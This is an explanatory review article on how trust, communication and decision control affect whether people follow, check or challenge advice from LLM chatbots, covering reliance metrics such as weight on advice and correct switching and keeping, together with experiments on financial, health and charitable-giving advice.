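# How trust, communication and control shape whether people follow or challenge advice from large language models

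## From advice to decision: the basic ideas

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in writing to what people type. People now ask chatbots that run on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for advice on health, money, work and relationships. The advice is sometimes wrong, and people often cannot tell at the time. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) want to know whether people follow the advice, look into it or dispute it, and whether their decisions are better or worse as a result.

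People now commonly ask AI for advice, including about their health. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. In the previous year, 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health, and 16% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care.

### A symptom and a question

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes one such decision that went wrong. A 63-year-old man in Switzerland had a spell of double vision in the days after a catheter ablation, a procedure to treat an irregular heartbeat. A specialist called this a harmless after-effect and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back.

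The visual disturbance came back. The man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him a trip for medical care, and the specialist's explanation had not satisfied him. He asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation. The reply confirmed that it was and listed medication, blood pressure changes and nerve stimulation as possible causes, but not stroke. It included advice to inform his doctor, along with a statement that such disturbances mostly pass by themselves within a short time. He stayed at home until a third episode began about 24 hours later, when he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a full stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting damage.

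A human specialist had already given the man much the same reassurance as ChatGPT, though the paper's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT. Both also gave him sound instructions that he did not follow. The specialist had told him what to do in exactly this situation, and ChatGPT advised him to tell his doctor, but he passed over that advice in favour of the comforting part of the reply. OpenAI has long since replaced the model he used, GPT-3.5, and a current one may well answer better, but people still go through the same steps between asking such a question and making such a decision.

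### The judge and the advisor

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before chatbots. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the set-up that most later work uses, the judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision, and the advisor offers an opinion or information but has no vote. In the usual laboratory version, the judge estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, sees the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers use the change between the judge's two answers to measure the advice's influence. They often express it as the weight on advice, which is that change divided by the difference between the advice and the judge's first estimate.

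*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) defines advice broadly to include information from one person, several people or an algorithm, whether or not the advisor argues for it. By this definition, ChatGPT's list of causes counts as advice, although ChatGPT never told the man to stay at home.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) divides advice-based decisions into three stages: people seek advice, they use it or don't, and the decision has consequences. Of the 143 studies reviewed, 68.5% dealt with using advice and only 29.4% with seeking it. In most laboratory studies, participants have no say in whether they receive advice.

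This gap makes the research harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's user starts the exchange and words the question. The man had asked ChatGPT only whether his symptom was possible after the procedure, and it answered that question. When Saenger and colleagues described his problem and asked "Could this be a stroke?", ChatGPT said it could be and warned against delaying care. Some people now consult chatbots routinely. An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) describes a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections who asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor.

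### Trust and reliance

The man seems to have trusted the answer, but everyday speech uses "trust" both for what people feel and for what they do. Lee and See separate the two in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machines. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, which borrows from social psychology, beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the person's intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

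Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote about colleagues and managers and defined trust slightly differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See read this as defining trust as an intention. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Mayer and colleagues also say that a person takes no risk merely by trusting, only by acting on that trust. In their model, people compare their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. This comparison is conceptual and can't be calculated, because trust and risk share no unit. The two accounts can be combined into workable definitions of trust as the willingness to depend on an adviser when the outcome is uncertain, and of reliance as letting the advice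 determine or change the decision.

Trust and reliance can occur without each other. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, because engaging it takes more effort than it saves, or because the operator is very sure of their own skill. Mayer and colleagues point out that people also cooperate with parties they distrust when some outside control would punish a betrayal, when little is at stake, or when they have no alternative.

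The last of these applies to many chatbot users. Among the Americans in KFF's poll who had used AI for health questions, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Trust and use are correlated. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 69% trusted AI tools at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. About three in ten of those who asked therefore did so without much trust. Asking a chatbot is also not the same as relying on its answer, and a poll taken at one time cannot show whether trust led people to use chatbots or using them increased trust.

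Some research still blurs the distinction between trusting advice and following it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* uses how far a person moves towards the advice as a behavioural measure of trust. This measure would count someone as trusting a chatbot even if they followed its advice reluctantly because they couldn't see a doctor.

Mayer and colleagues base trust on the other party's ability, benevolence (does it wish me well?) and integrity (does it keep to principles I accept?). Ability applies easily enough to a machine, though they stress that it is specific to a domain, so skill at one task does not imply skill at another. Benevolence is harder to apply, because their definition of trust covers only parties whom people see as acting with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See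 look instead to the designers, whose purposes a machine embodies, and add that people may attribute motives to a machine once it takes on human traits such as speech. A chatbot that writes in friendly sentences encourages this more than an autopilot does.

### Four ways it can turn out

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or reject it. That makes four combinations.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
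|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Older work on automation calls the two errors misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. In the example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Overreliance gets more attention, perhaps partly because lost benefits make the news less often than groundings.

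Overreliance in a single case does not mean that the person was foolish. If an adviser is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person deciding alone is right in 60, always following the adviser leads to ten errors, all of them overreliance, while never following it leads to forty. To get more than 90 right, the person has to reject at least some of the ten wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. Appropriate reliance requires this ability to tell good advice from bad, which a general attitude of trust or suspicion cannot provide. Rejecting wrong advice also does not guarantee a right decision, because the person's own answer may be wrong too.

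In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "overreliance" more broadly, to mean relying on an LLM beyond its warranted capabilities. They also point out that the table works only if someone can judge whether the advice was right, and there may be no agreed answer to a question about a career or a marriage. For such questions, they propose judging reliance by outcomes. A person overrelies if they use the model and miss their goal, and underrelies if they don't use it and miss a goal they could have reached only with its help. This makes the terms usable for personal advice, but it would count following good advice as overreliance when bad luck leads to a bad outcome.

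### What is different about advice from a language model

Most research on AI advice before LLMs dealt with systems that predict a single label, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or an applicant will repay a loan, which a person could accept or reject. A chatbot writes paragraphs, and one reply may contain a dozen claims of varying quality. The man with double vision received an answer that combined a true statement (visual disturbances can occur), an incomplete list of causes, a sensible instruction and a misleading forecast. He relied on some of it, so there is no simple yes or no answer to whether he "followed the advice". Ibrahim and colleagues note more generally that people may accept the direction of an answer while doubting a fact in it, or the reverse.

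An LLM's paragraphs are also just as fluent when they are false. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how models reproduce the outward signs of expertise, such as assertive phrasing, orderly structure and citations. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six LLM-generated case citations, none of which referred to a real case. A web search at least gives readers documents to compare. Biswas and Lin (2026) observe in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that with a chatbot, the same system may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence.

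However, a chatbot's user, unlike a smoke alarm's, can ask for reasons, add a forgotten detail or object. One more question might have been enough in the Swiss case. But the second answer comes from the same source as the first, and influence spreads over many turns, so neither the user nor a researcher can easily tell which sentence changed the decision. An early suggestion may have shaped how the user frames everything after it.

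The same chatbot will discuss a rash, a tenancy agreement and a quarrel with a sister in the same even prose, but a good answer about the tenancy agreement is weak evidence that it will be right about the rash. Users therefore need what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that varies with the particular function of the system. They use calibration for the match between trust and what the system can actually do. People calibrate largely by watching performance. Someone who lives with the same alarm for a year, for example, learns roughly how often it goes off for nothing. An LLM has no fixed error rate to learn, because how often it errs depends on the subject, the wording of the question (as in the stroke example) and the version of the model, which the company may change. Users may also never find out that an answer was wrong. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 56% of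 American adults felt confident they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots, but it is hard to see what they could base that confidence on without regular feedback.

Better models will not simply remove the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become rarer and harder to detect, since the text around them will be more convincing. Equally important, habitually rejecting a model's advice does more harm the more often the model is right.

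### Where trust, communication and control come in

A person with a problem, and usually some initial view of it, asks a model a question, reads the reply, responds and then acts. In responding, they may accept the reply and move on, check it by asking what it is based on, or challenge it by disagreeing. Chat logs record the questions and responses but, as Biswas and Lin note, little of the user's private beliefs or later decisions.

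Trust acts at two of these points, affecting whether people ask a chatbot at all and how closely they examine the reply. Communication starts with the user's question, which shapes the kind of answer the model gives. It also includes how sure and warm the reply sounds, whether it gives sources, and what it mentions first. Communication can change reliance by changing trust or, more directly, by making doubts easier or harder to notice.

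Decision control is a person's power over whether advice appears, when it appears, what it covers and whether anyone carries it out. A scheme that Lee and See take from earlier research helps to grade this control by whether automation gathers information, analyses it, selects a decision or implements one. A chatbot that lists possible causes of double vision leaves the choice with the user. One that outputs "wait until Monday" has selected a decision, and a software agent that cancels the appointment has implemented it. Users can learn about a system that gathers information by comparing its output with the raw data while still deciding for themselves, but they can observe a system that acts for them only by letting it act.

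Control lets a person reject bad advice but doesn't give them a reason to. The man in Switzerland had almost complete control. Nobody forced the advice on him, he could have asked again, and the emergency department was open.

Experience with advice also affects how much people trust the next answer. According to Lee and See, people who distrust a system don't use it and so never see it do well, while people who trust it highly may monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Trust can also survive a bad outcome. When his doctors later confronted the man about what had happened, he called their explanation "partly incomprehensible" and ChatGPT's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment".

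## How reliance is measured

To find out whether someone relied on advice, researchers have to know what that person would have decided without it. Nobody knows what the man with double vision would have done without ChatGPT, and he might have stayed at home anyway. The judge-advisor set-up avoids this problem because the judge answers both before and after seeing the advice. Researchers also have to know whether the advice was right before they can tell whether relying on it was a mistake.

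### Weight on advice

For numerical estimates, researchers usually compute the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, a study in which people estimated distances between cities, someone guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, is advised that it covers 500 km, and settles on 450 km. They moved 50 of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A person who ignores the advice gets 0, and one who adopts it fully gets 1. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically report an average of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgement. But that average could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way, or that three people in ten adopt the advice fully while the other seven ignore it.

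The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treated these cases, 0.67% of the total, as missing. Advice that is close to the first estimate causes more trouble because it stays in the data. If the first estimate is 400 km and the advice is 404 km, a person who stays at 400 km gets a weight of 0, while one who rounds up to 410 km gets 2.5.

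Values outside the range from 0 to 1 also appear when people overshoot distant advice or move away from it, and studies handle them differently. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* changed such values to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed them, and *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* excluded only values above 2 or below −1. About 3% of cases fell outside the range in each of the first two studies, and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that overshooting alone made up about 6% of cases in earlier research. Some studies, including *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, use absolute differences, which hide the direction of a change. A person who hears "500 km" and moves from 400 km down to 350 km then gets the same 0.5 as a person who moves up to 450 km. These differences in method probably have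 little effect on the averages, but they make comparisons between studies less exact than they look.

A bigger limitation is that the weight doesn't take into account whether the advice was good. A weight of 1 gives the exact answer if the true distance is 500 km, but if it is 430 km, a weight of 0.3 gives the exact answer and a weight of 1 increases the error from 30 km to 70 km.

### Why agreement cannot reveal overreliance

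Many decisions have no middle option, such as whether the man with double vision should go to hospital or stay at home. For these decisions, the simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that had tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight of them reported an agreement rate, usually among other measures.

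Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom needs attention today. Both are right on 50, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and neither is right on 10, so the AI gets 80 right and the person, working alone, gets 60. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 60 cases. The person would therefore have a 60% agreement rate without ever looking at the AI's advice.

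Now suppose the person does look at the AI's advice, and 90 of the final answers match the AI's. The person sided with the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and kept their own answer in the other 10. If those 10 are exactly the cases in which only the person was right, the final score is 90. If the AI was right in all 10, the score is 70. Counting switches doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because the person switched 30 times in both.

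Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how the frequency with which people follow an AI relates in general to the accuracy of their decisions. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases, a person who follows it seven times can get between four and ten right. They get all ten right if they override only its three errors, but just four if they follow all three errors and override three correct answers. Even when a person follows the AI every time, researchers need to know how often it was wrong to identify overreliance.

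### Two rates instead of one

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes computing two rates using only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree.

- **Correct switching** (their term is "relative AI reliance"): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
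- **Correct keeping** ("relative self-reliance"): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A person who can always tell good advice from bad scores 1 on both switching and keeping. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 for switching and 0 for keeping, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

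Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person's initial answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the advice played any part when the person repeats that answer. Older studies often include these cases, which changes the result a good deal. In the 100 cases above, the AI is wrong in 20. A person with a correct-keeping rate of 0.4 ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 16 of those 20, but had already given that answer before seeing the advice in 10 of the 16. The older method gives overreliance in 16 of 20 cases (80%), and the newer one gives 6 of 10 (60%).

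Because of this exclusion, neither rate reflects the effect of advice that confirms a wrong answer, which may make a person surer of it or stop them from looking further. The Swiss man, for example, was hoping for a harmless explanation when ChatGPT supplied one. Both rates also require a first answer, but people often consult a chatbot before settling on one. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may anchor on their first answer, so asking for one could itself change how much they rely on the advice.

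Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched correctly in 29.6% of the relevant cases and kept correctly in 71.9%. A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict. This group switched correctly more often, in 38.9% of the relevant cases, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. They kept correctly in 69.5%, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

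The researchers concluded that the highlighting had not simply made people follow the AI more. That inference is shaky because failing to detect a drop does not show that there was none, and each participant had only about four relevant reviews for each rate. Still, the researchers could not have examined the question at all with an agreement rate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with more correct switching but less correct keeping than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. A single score would have combined this gain and loss.

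### What the rates do to the final score

With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the person in the 100-case example gets 78 answers right: the 50 on which both the person and the AI were right, 0.8 × 30 = 24 from switching to the AI's correct answer, and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from keeping their own correct answer. That is more than the 60 the person would get right alone, but less than the 80 the AI would get right alone and the 90 that perfect choices between the two answers would give.

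The person can partly tell good advice from bad, following 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice in these disagreements. That isn't enough to beat the AI, because its advice in these cases is right three times as often as it is wrong. At a switching rate of 0.8, the person would need a keeping rate above 0.6. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results better than both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, human–AI combinations don't meet that standard.

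If the AI improves to 95 right answers while the person stays at 60, both are right in 57 cases, only the AI in 38, only the person in 3, and neither in 2. The same two rates give 57 + 30.4 + 1.2 = 88.6 correct decisions. That is better than before, but the person's gap behind the AI has grown from 2 points to 6.4. Needless overriding now loses 7.6 correct answers, while catching the AI's errors gains only 1.2. Even a person who caught all three catchable errors would score only 90.4 without also switching more often. The example assumes that people's rates stay the same as models improve, which they may not.

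The share of correct decisions can rise simply because people follow an AI more often, so it helps to measure separately how they respond to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice on used-car prices from an AI that was right in 75% of cases by design, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 75%. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications, with written explanations. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), mostly because they followed the AI more. They followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

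### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that labelling errors case by case can lead to contradictions. The person who scored 78 made 22 errors, and 16 of them matched wrong advice from the AI, which suggests too much reliance. But the person would have scored 80 by always following the AI, which suggests too little reliance.

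Their measure separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person picks the cases. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI, and then compare three scores:

1. The score of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right.
2. The best score anyone could get while siding with the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
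3. The real person's score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the ideal score and the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. It comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the gap between that best score and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's gain over the person or the AI alone, whichever scores higher. The table shows the undivided losses, in points.

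| | AI gets 80 right | AI gets 95 right |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 60 |
| Person with advice (rates 0.8 and 0.4) | 78 | 88.6 |
| Ideal choice between the two answers | 90 | 98 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 5.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 3.6 |

With the weaker AI, the person sides with it in 24 + 6 = 30 of the 40 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker would. All 12 lost points come from misjudging which 30 to choose, so telling this person to trust AI more or less wouldn't fix the problem. Someone who always follows the AI scores 80 and has the opposite problem, with a reliance loss of 10 and no discrimination loss. If the first person's rates stay the same with the stronger AI, they side with it in about 32 of 41 disagreements, when 38 would be ideal, and most of the loss now comes from following it too rarely.

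These figures assume that something in each case reveals who is right. If the AI's errors were completely unpredictable, the ideal decision-maker would always follow it and score 80, and the person who sided with it in 30 of 40 disagreements would be relying on it too little. Whether someone relies on the AI too much or too little therefore depends on what they could have known, which researchers have to estimate. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming the ideal decision-maker knew the observed right answers, and a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases.

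Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had given people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

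The measure also allows for some errors being worse than others. A missed stroke is far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, so a person may reasonably override an AI's reassurance even when the AI is probably right. The two rates used by Schemmer and colleagues count every error equally.

### Asking people and watching them

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. In the hotel-review experiment, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from 1 to 7. Average trust was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, although the rate of correct switching differed by nine percentage points between the two conditions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI also followed its recommendations more, but the correlation was 0.425, which leaves about 82%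 of the variation in following unexplained.

No one can say whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for an AI that is right 80% of the time. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) avoided this problem by asking 240 people how accurate they believed the AI was, which researchers can compare directly with its actual accuracy. Participants also chose between accepting the AI's output and acting on their own. The researchers call this delegation and distinguish it from consultation, in which a person gets ideas from an AI but edits or discards them. Much everyday chatbot use is closer to consultation, which an accept-or-reject choice does not measure.

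For longer exchanges, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing a user's draft with the final text and recording whether the user opens sources or asks follow-up questions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded behaviour in more detail. They had 77 people use a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, they compared participants' scores with and without the chatbot. During the tasks, a browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a program to group similar stretches, and looked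 for groups associated with high or low overreliance.

They found five patterns:

- **Copying.** In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading first.** People with low overreliance tended to spend time on the task page at the start, before turning to the chatbot.
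- **Going back.** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing.** People with high overreliance moved large blocks of text, while those with low overreliance changed particular words and sentences.
- **Hesitating.** Some people with high overreliance paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answer anyway.

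The last pattern makes it harder to count questions as a sign of scrutiny. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors, and one participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to predict overreliance in new users. They had also told participants to use the chatbot, which probably raised everyone's reliance. More importantly, they scored participants only on the errors they had planted. Pasting a whole paragraph is a sensible way to save time unless the paragraph is wrong, in which case it is overreliance, and the log looks the same either way. Researchers who label real conversations have no planted errors, so they have to judge whether the user should have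 objected.

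## What trust predicts and what it does not

People trust or distrust a chatbot to some degree before they read its first answer. This depends partly on disposition, since some people trust machines, or anyone, more readily than others. It also depends on what they believe about the particular chatbot, mostly how competent it is and whether it means well. Both then change with experience, especially when people catch the chatbot in an error.

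People's general propensity to trust appears to be a poor guide to what they do with advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) note in *Adjust for Trust* that earlier studies found it did not predict reliance on AI.

The American business school MIT Sloan describes research in which people rated human advisers as more competent than AI advisers on financial, technological, medical and career problems. Even when told the two were about equally competent, most people preferred a human and would pay more for one. That preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing, so a person can choose a chatbot without thinking it is more competent.

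The evidence on benevolence is mixed. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* reports experiments in which people imagined getting investment advice from their romantic partner, from an AI, or from a partner who used AI. They were more willing to listen to the partner, with or without AI, than to the AI alone. Feeling that the adviser cared about their finances mattered more to this willingness than confidence in the adviser's ability to analyse data.

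*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that giving people a reason to doubt a chatbot's good intentions made little difference to its influence. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one so clearly better that nobody had reason to prefer the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was not measurably smaller among participants who learned that it belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

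People in the partner experiments said whom they would listen to, while those in the fund experiment heard the chatbot's arguments. People may judge an adviser by its motives when they know little else about it, and by its arguments once they have heard some.

### Aversion, appreciation and errors

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the term "algorithm aversion" well known with a 2015 paper of that name. Their participants could tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or to those of a human, often themselves. People who had first seen the model's forecasts and how accurate they were became less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the human. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

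Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people numerical advice on questions such as how much a person in a photograph weighed, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those told it came from an algorithm relied on it more. The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make errors and mostly adjusted their own estimates, while Dietvorst's had seen errors and had to choose one forecaster.

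Both papers predate chatbots and concern algorithms that produced numbers. An LLM's typical error is a hallucination, a false statement that reads like a true one, and users may not notice it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations. Among those who used LLMs, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant loss.

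This looks much milder than what Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the two results are only roughly comparable. Only 68% of the users knew they had encountered a hallucination, so some of those whose trust was unchanged may never have noticed one. Some who reported a big loss of trust probably lost it during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. The survey also measured self-reported trust, while Dietvorst and colleagues recorded whose forecasts people chose to tie their pay to.

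About 11% of the users said that they deliberately varied their trust with the situation, rather than describing a general rise or fall. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on what the user needs it for, so this person is probably varying their willingness to act on it, which should depend on how serious an error would be.

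### Preferring a human, following the machine

When researchers ask people to imagine receiving advice, people usually trust human advisers more than AI. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans imagined getting stock-market advice from human experts, AI or both together. They believed human analysts most and AI least, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024).

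Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, found that such preferences predict little about how people use advice once they have it. Their three experiments, with more than 1,250 people, were published in 2026 in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then studied some investment options and made a provisional decision, with real money at stake. A randomly assigned adviser, either human or AI, recommended an amount, and participants could revise their own. In all three experiments, participants took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's.

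*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster, gives more detail on two experiments reported earlier, apparently two of the three. In the first, 138 people played 32 rounds of the investment game, and in the second, another 578 played 26. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifference. In the first experiment, the average rating was 56.8 and the average weight on advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference in weight between human and AI advisers. The second experiment replicated these results.

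The average preference rating was 56.8, so the typical participant was close to indifferent, which makes it less surprising that they treated the two advisers alike. But people with strong preferences put more weight on advice from the source they preferred. Musso (2024), in a conference abstract on the same experiments, suggests that preference and the use of advice are independent, which is too strong given this exception.

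People's intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between human and AI advisers did. This makes sense because participants advised by an AI had no human adviser to choose instead, and someone who would have preferred a human may still think the AI is worth hearing.

In the one experiment of the three that measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a given recommendation is sound. A person who worries about AI's effect on jobs, for example, can still find a suggested investment sensible. The experiments did not test whether the recommendations were good, so it is unclear whether people gained or lost by responding to them despite distrusting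 AI.

The gap between choice and behaviour was even wider with advice from ChatGPT. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people, again with money at stake, received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But in an experiment where people could choose their adviser freely, most picked the professional. The proposed explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see what it recommends. Seeing interim results for their investments weakened people's preference for ChatGPT's advice. This resembles what happened to Dietvorst's participants, but a poor investment result is weaker evidence against an adviser than a wrong forecast, because a sound investment can lose money through bad luck.

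Research described by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, found something similar. Among people who had not read the answers, 72% said they would not prefer one from AI. The share was 53% among people who read the answers knowing which came from AI, and 46% among those who read them without knowing. These figures suggest that the AI label put some people off, but that reading the answers made more difference.

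*Dissociated Responses to AI* reports two survey studies in which an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's, even though they consistently trusted and approved of the AI adviser less. The paper suggests that people process the content of advice separately from its source, so they can be averse to an algorithm and still be persuaded by it.

### Higher ratings, same donations

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people thought better of an AI adviser than of a human one but did not act differently as a result.

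Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third decided without advice. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who acted as advisers.

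People rated the LLM as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference, and as more rational and more convincing by similar margins. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

The advisers' recommendations probably explain much of this, since someone who trusts one adviser more than another has no reason to act differently if both recommend the same thing. When asked directly how to split the money, the LLM gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, it adapted to the person it was talking to. It suggested an amount in about 64% of its chats, on average £36.70, while human advisers did so in a third of theirs, on average £35.90.

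Participants also don't seem to have simply adopted these suggestions, which were higher on average than the donations in any of the three groups. Before the chat, participants said how much they would give, and that amount strongly predicted what they gave afterwards. Dividing a windfall with a charity depends on one's own values, and people making such decisions may want to talk with an adviser more than they want its answer.

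Maier and colleagues truthfully told participants whether their adviser was a human or an LLM. Everyone advised by the LLM believed what they were told, but only 64% of those advised by a human did. The ratings of human advisers therefore include some from people who thought they were rating a machine. When the researchers kept only the people who believed their adviser was human, the donation results and most of the ratings stayed the same.

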